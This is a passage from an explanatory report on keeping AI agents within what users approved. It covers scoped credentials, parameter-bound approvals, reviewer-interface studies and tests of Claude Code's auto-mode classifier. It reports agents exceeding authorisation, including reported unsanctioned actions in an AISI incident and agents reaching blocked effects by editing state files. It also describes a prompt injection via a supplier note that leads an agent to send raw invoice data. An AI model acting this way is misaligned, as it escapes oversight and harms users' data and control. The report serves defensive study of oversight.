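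Agents sometimes misjudge what a user has authorised. Software outside the model therefore has to keep a record of what the user approved and check the agent's actions against it.

**Limited credentials** prevent most added steps. For the cleanup, the company could issue a temporary token that can move log files and delete the disks on an approved list but has no access to snapshots. A token without access to monitoring settings would probably have stopped both of the agents that OpenAI described. But permissions are often broader than a plan. If the cloud provider can grant permission to delete snapshots only for the whole account, a token that lets the agent delete the snapshot the engineer approved also lets it delete the others.

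**Approval tied to exact parameters** fills that gap. Instead of recording that the engineer accepted step six, the software records something like this:

```
action:     delete_snapshot
target:     snap-0417
condition:  other_backups(disk) > 0
expires:    today, 17:00
uses:       1
```

When the agent requests a deletion, the software compares the request with the record and refuses to delete any snapshot other than the approved one. The agent must not be able to edit the record. For a script, recording the name is not enough, because the agent could change the contents after approval. The record should also include a fingerprint computed from the contents, which would no longer match if the script changed.

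A plan can specify exact parameters only if someone knows them in advance. In the storage task, the agent could first examine the account with read-only access and then submit the full list of disks and snapshots. The engineer would have more to read, so it makes sense to require exact values for deletions and accept a range for harmless steps, such as moving any log file older than ninety days.

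**Checks before each step** test whether the approval still fits the facts. If the software tests the condition in the record immediately before deleting `snap-0417`, it will detect whether somebody has deleted the other backup since the approval. Another process could still remove the other backup between the test and the deletion, unless the provider can carry out both as a single operation.

Some departures don't show up in any single request, so OpenAI also uses a monitor that reviews the run as a whole. It looks for signs that the model is bypassing a user's limits, and can pause the session and alert the user. The timing of such a check matters. In the AISI incident, the unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, but the institute discovered them only on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. The institute stopped all runs within an hour of the alert. AISI's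 *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute has since tightened its controls on internet access and added monitoring that works during a run.

**Expiry** limits the time in which the facts can change after approval. Suppose each of forty unused disks has a 0.5% chance per day of coming back into use. The chance that at least one is in use again is under 1% an hour after approval, 18% after a day and 75% after a week. An approval that expires at the end of the afternoon avoids most of that risk. Limiting it to a single use prevents it from becoming a standing permission. But if approvals expire too quickly, the engineer has to keep renewing them and may soon do so without checking.

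**Staged commitment** puts the reversible part of an action first. The agent's token might only allow it to move disks into a holding area, where a separate program deletes them after fourteen days. If a machine fails because its disk is missing, someone can put the disk back before then. The company pays for two more weeks of storage, which is usually cheap compared with losing the data.

This works well for things that people use often and badly for backups. Nobody opens the snapshot in step six until the customer database fails, so it could sit in the holding area for fourteen days without anyone missing it. The delay would help only if the company tried to restore the database from its other backups during that time and found there were none.

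Like CaMeL's fixed programs, these controls don't correct a mistake in the approved plan. The agent may discover such a mistake while carrying out the plan, for example by finding a note that the snapshot is the database's backup. The approval should therefore permit the deletion but not require it, so the agent can stop and report what it found without asking anyone first.

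## Ways to make review more effective

Software can hold an agent to an approved plan, but a reviewer still has to recognise mistakes in the plan, such as step six in the storage bill example. Designers have tried to improve review by changing what reviewers see, when the agent asks for approval, how reviewers work, and whether the reviewer is a person. These changes make an agent safer only if they raise the catch rate, and some have made reviewers faster or more confident without raising it.

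### Clearer records of the agent's work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies that used Magentic-UI, the Microsoft prototype that asks users to approve plans and irreversible actions. Each study had 12 participants, who worked at a large technology company. In the studies, they mainly checked an agent's finished work.

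In the first study, participants used the ordinary display, which lists each step with summaries in between. One task was to find out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them worked out the right answer.

The second study compared three ways of summarising the same kind of record:

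- a flowchart of the agent's actions
- a short text with links to screenshots
- a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy, with a list of the assumptions the agent had made

People recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. Participants used each design on different tasks, so the ranking is uncertain, but their explanations help account for it. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart can show a sensible process even when the agent misread a page.

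In the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full record, so that clicking a requirement brought up the relevant screenshot and text. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this design and four with the ordinary display. Half of the answers were wrong. The researchers measured effects with Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

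When participants correctly identified an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new design and 271 with the old one (*g* = -0.65). Overall accuracy barely changed (*g* = 0.18), as participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new design and 35 with the old one. When participants missed an error, they were more confident with the new design, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 (*g* = 0.85).

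The published averages imply that participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the small gain in accuracy came entirely from accepting two more correct answers. A study of 12 people could easily have missed a real improvement. Participants could use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the displays.

The higher confidence may have come partly from the checklist's green ticks. The researchers wrote the checklists by hand and followed the agent's record, so a requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as met still got a tick. In the storage example, a tick beside "snapshot belongs to a finished project" would reassure the engineer without showing whether the snapshot was a backup. An entry under assumptions such as "nobody needs this snapshot as a backup" would be more useful, because the engineer would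 know what to look up. But an agent that never considered that someone might need the backup wouldn't list that assumption.

### Showing what an action would complete

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, published in November 2026, describes a user who asks an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file and ask to send it to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted, so a reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to refuse it.

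One research interface shows the exact words of the user's original restriction and the combined effect of the request and the earlier steps. In the invoice example, it shows that the agent built the attachment from raw rows and would now send it to the auditor. Each statement links to the recorded events behind it. The reviewer still has to judge whether the action is a violation, because the interface doesn't label it as one.

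Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them on requests that violated the user's restrictions. The researchers divided them equally among four interfaces.

| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Description with exact parameters | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Parameters, restriction and full event log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
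| Same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The benefit of organising that information around the consequence is less certain. After statistical adjustment, organising it this way reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the plausible range was from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. It made no difference for violations that depended on a chain of several steps. Reviewers saw either the log or the consequence view, and in each case they approved 7 of 30 of these unsafe requests.

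Reviewers with more information also took about twice as long and refused more legitimate requests. In the earlier example, where a good plan gains 10 and a harmful one loses 100, moving from the first interface to the last would raise a plan's average value from 2.75 to 5.31 if one plan in ten was harmful. If only one in a hundred was harmful, the average would fall slightly, from 8.53 to 8.26, because refusing more good plans would lose more value than catching more harmful ones would save. The last interface therefore suits requests that are unusually likely to be harmful or could do unusually large damage.

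A reviewer could also trust a wrong consequence statement, which the experiment didn't test because all its statements were correct. In a separate test, the monitor that produces the statements detected 107 of 120 violations. When the monitor could block actions without asking anyone, two small open-weight models carried out forbidden actions in 6 and 7 of 120 runs, down from 52 and 58. With blocking, each model also completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate runs. The monitor needs a complete record of the agent's actions, and when part of the record was missing, legitimate completion fell to 76.7%.

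### Fewer requests at better moments

A company can keep detailed review for the requests that need it by sorting actions according to how easily someone could undo them and how much harm they could do. The storage cleanup might be sorted like this:

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Possible harm | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compress the invoice archive | Yes | Small | Run and log |
| Clear out old test results | No | Small | Check automatically |
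| Detach a disk | Yes | An outage in the meantime | Check automatically that no machine is using it |
| Delete a snapshot | No | Loss of the customer database | Ask a person, with a list of other backups |

The sorting has to depend on the type of action, not on the agent's opinion of a particular target. The agent believes the snapshot in step six is worthless, so if it rated the stakes itself, it would put the deletion in the same class as the test results. *PegasusAI Studio* has a fixed rule of this kind for submitting computations.

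The timing of review also matters. Salerno and colleagues mention an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred confirming an agent's work at points during a task to confirming it only at the end. That doesn't show they caught more errors, but confirmation at the end would be useless for step six because the snapshot would already be gone.

Users could also write the sorting rules themselves, but in Yan's experiment, people who did so blocked fewer unrequested actions than people who had to approve or reject every action. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 20.1 percentage points, with a plausible range of 8.1 to 32.1.

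Most of the participants' rules were "ask" rules, so participants still had to decide when prompted. The simulated assistant carried out 148 unrequested actions in this group. Participants had approved 133 of them when prompted, and only 15 ran under an "allow" rule. Rules also didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent writing them.

Yan added people to the rule-writing group after the initial random assignment, which weakens the comparison. Even so, the figures suggest that a rule helps mainly when it removes a decision. "Never delete a snapshot unless the provider lists another backup" would save the database even if the engineer was distracted, whereas "ask before deleting" only postpones the decision.

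A system also has to determine which rules cover each tool. Yan built a program that uses a language model to sort tools by their descriptions. In a simulation of "never" rules, the program failed to block 14% of the tools the rules prohibited and wrongly blocked 4% of the others.

### Supporting the reviewer

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising agents wears down the abilities it requires. They want developers and employers to take the reviewer's needs as seriously as the agent's capabilities. Their position paper collects proposals from earlier research and adds a few, but doesn't test them.

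Some of the proposals slow the reviewer down on purpose. The engineer might have to write down which snapshots look safe to delete before seeing the agent's list, or answer a question such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" Other proposals change the reviewer's job. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks, and have them regularly do the work without AI, much as Bainbridge recommended for plant operators. They could also make sure the reviewer doesn't benefit from approving, for example by not assigning the cleanup review to an engineer whose bonus depends on a lower storage bill.

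Mitchell and colleagues also propose measuring the quality of review. A company could watch for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, or check whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. These signs are indirect, since a reviewer can look at the relevant information and still approve a mistake. In the life-support experiment by Manzey and colleagues, most of the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened all the evidence against it.

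Planted errors, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries, give more direct evidence. The company would occasionally add a harmful step to a plan, record whether the reviewer rejects it, and make sure the step can't run. This would let the company estimate its catch rate, which it can't get from the number of plans people reject. It might also keep reviewers alert, because people miss fewer targets when targets are less rare. The estimate would be too high if the planted steps were easier to spot than real mistakes. For example, the company would learn little about how an engineer would handle step six by planting an obvious "delete the production database" step.

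Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance. Employers could use the data to judge performance, and reviewers might then learn to produce good figures, for example by leaving each request open for longer.

Prompting people to think before they accept advice has had mixed results in tests. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises earlier work in which such prompts reduced automation bias in single decisions more reliably than explanations did. But three versions failed in an experiment where 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. The same summary reports five studies in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task.

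*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts for people reviewing AI plans. In the study, 214 people reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error such as a missing step. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to consider what would happen if an important step failed or changed. A third did both, and a fourth just pressed a button to continue.

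People prompted to look for assumptions accepted fewer flawed plans than those prompted to consider what might go wrong, and Ghosh and colleagues recommend the assumptions prompt. But they found no significant difference in overreliance between the assumptions group and the group without a prompt. After they adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group had lower odds of giving accurate feedback, at 0.45 times those of the group without a prompt. If 60% of feedback were accurate without a prompt, about 40% would be accurate with the assumptions prompt.

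The raw and adjusted results conflict, so the experiment doesn't establish that either prompt helps. Participants also saw the finished draft beside the plan, whereas an engineer approving a storage cleanup would have no finished result to look at. Participants rated doing both exercises as the most helpful, although it didn't make their judgements significantly more accurate. A company that chose its review process by asking reviewers what helped could therefore end up with one that doesn't improve accuracy.

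### How auto mode decides

The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode caught 89% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's test, while people caught 13.6%. It is one of several checks that each action passes through:

1. Claude Code applies the rules that the user or employer has written. According to Anthropic's documentation, a "deny" rule blocks an action in every mode. An "ask" rule takes effect before the classifier and always sends the request to a person. An "allow" rule lets an action run, but auto mode drops rules broad enough to permit almost any program.
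2. Tools that can only read or search run without review, as do edits to files inside the project.
3. Most shell commands and other remaining actions go to the classifier. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not what the tools returned.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude tries a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval.

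Withholding tool outputs from the classifier keeps instructions in a malicious web page or file from reaching it directly, but also removes useful evidence. For example, the classifier would not see a reply from the cloud provider that identified the snapshot as the database's only backup. Anthropic has filled some of these gaps by giving the classifier the current state of the project before a command that could discard unsaved code, and information on whether the destination is public or private before code leaves the machine.

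The classifier is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to outside parties. Even a user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Companies can add other actions to this category. If a check on Anthropic's servers returns no verdict, Claude Code denies the action.

A company could therefore use auto mode for the storage cleanup and write an "ask" rule for deleting snapshots. The engineer would see requests to delete snapshots but not the routine ones.

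### Outside tests of auto mode

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode in April 2026 with AmPermBench, a set of 128 prompts for managing software systems. Each prompt made the user's purpose clear but left open how much the agent could change or how risky the change was. Auto mode missed 81% of the unauthorised actions the agent attempted.

Part of the problem was that file edits inside the project were exempt from the classifier. They made up 93 of the 253 actions that changed something. When the expected command was unavailable, agents often got the same effect by editing a file that recorded the system's state. On cleanup tasks, which most resemble the storage example, auto mode missed 92.9% of the unauthorised actions.

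The classifier also did badly on the 160 actions it did review, missing 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocking 31.9% of the legitimate ones. The prompts were deliberately ambiguous, so these rates don't contradict the much lower miss rates Anthropic has reported on other kinds of cases. Anthropic has also strengthened the classifier since April. But step six is an ambiguous case too, because a request to cut the storage bill doesn't specify which snapshots the company can do without.

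A model that reviews actions can be too strict. *DelegationBench* (2026) cites an evaluation in which models mistakenly held up authorised work far more often than they mistakenly allowed unsafe work. The balance of errors seems to depend on the cases and the instructions, so a company needs to measure both kinds of error on its own work.

Anthropic commissioned two further tests. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, added synthetic attacks to records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of these attacks before Anthropic improved it and 7% afterward. Another company, Trajectory Labs, tried 720 times to hijack Claude models running in auto mode through text the models read, and never succeeded. That result is weak evidence of the classifier's effectiveness, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded even when the latest models had no safeguards beyond their own training.

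Automated reviewers, like people, can miss what a command such as `python3 setup.py` does if they read only the command. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built Caper, which runs each command in a sandbox before deciding whether to allow it. Caper saves the sandbox's state, runs the command without network access, and gives a reviewing model a short report of the files changed and the connections attempted. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, it restores the saved state and tells the agent why the model rejected the command.

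On 682 tasks from an existing benchmark, 6.7% of runs with Caper ended in harm, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% for six other systems, including auto mode. The researchers also built 102 tasks that hid the harm inside a harmless-looking tool. With Caper, 7.8% of these ended in harm, compared with 35.3% to 94.1% for the other systems. Caper wrongly blocked only 1% of matching tasks in which the tool was safe. Auto mode used an OpenAI model as its classifier in this test, so its results don't measure the version Anthropic ships.

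Caper can't rehearse an action on an outside system. For example, trying to delete a cloud snapshot from a sandbox without network access would fail. To preview the deletion, the company would need either a simulated deletion offered by the provider or a separate program that looks up what depends on the snapshot.

### When one model approves another

The agent in auto mode can't write its own verdict, so proposing and approving remain separate. This gives less protection if the agent and the reviewer make the same mistakes. If an agent proposes ten harmful actions, a reviewer that misses 11% of harmful actions would let through about one. But the agent proposed those ten because they seemed acceptable to it, and a similar model with the same evidence may agree. If the reviewer missed 70% of them, seven would go through.

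The classifier is often closely related to the agent. It runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default, so it may be reviewing another Claude model or another copy of itself. However, the classifier checks whether an action exceeds the user's request, while the agent tries to finish the task. None of the tests of auto mode measured how often the two models make the same error.

Caper's results suggest that separate evidence matters at least as much as a separate model. Wu and colleagues also ran Caper inside Claude Code in place of the built-in classifier, with the same OpenAI model as the reviewer. Harm on the tasks with hidden behaviour fell to 6.9%, lower than with any of the six existing systems. For the storage cleanup, a second copy of the agent's model that could see the provider's list of backups might catch more than a different model that saw only the agent's plan.

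Replacing the human reviewer with a classifier also changes who has authority. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the user keeps formal authority, because they can write rules or leave auto mode. The classifier has real authority over most of the actions it reviews, and Anthropic shapes those decisions by writing the classifier's default rules and choosing its default model. When a user approves a plan, the first option Claude Code normally offers is to accept it and continue in auto mode, so a single answer approves the steps and lets the classifier judge how the agent carries them out.

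AI can also help reviewers while leaving the decision to them. In 2022, researchers at OpenAI found that criticisms written by a language model helped people find flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. In a later OpenAI study of code, critic models caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone, with fewer false reports.

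A critic probably has to explain its objection. In Yan's experiment, a model picked out requests for people to decide but didn't say what was wrong with them, and people were no better at refusing the unrequested actions. For step six, a useful critic would point out that the plan never checks for another backup, which the engineer can confirm in a minute.

### Which remedies raise the catch rate

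The table compares the remedies that researchers tested on people. The tests used different tasks, so the catch rates are comparable only within a row.

| Remedy | Catch rate | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Linked checklist (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues) | 54% with or without it | Faster when people found an error, more confident when they missed one |
| Full event log instead of a short description (*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*) | Rose from 45% to 68% | More than twice as slow |
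| Consequence view instead of the log (same study) | Rose from 68% to 76%, but uncertain | Slightly faster |
| User-written rules instead of approving everything (Yan) | Fell from 60% to 40% | Fewer prompts, no reliable saving of time |
| Question about assumptions (Ghosh and colleagues) | No reliable gain over no prompt | No detectable increase in workload |

Reviewers did better when they received facts that the original request left out. This was also true of automated review, where Caper improved on other systems by showing the reviewing model what a command had done. Rearranging information, asking people to reflect and showing fewer prompts had weaker or less consistent effects.

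However, extra facts take time to read. The median time with the consequence view was about 33 seconds per request, so forty storage requests would take about 22 minutes, and an engineer who faced that every day might soon stop reading. Sorting requests may not raise the catch rate by itself, but it could leave the engineer with only one or two deletions to investigate.
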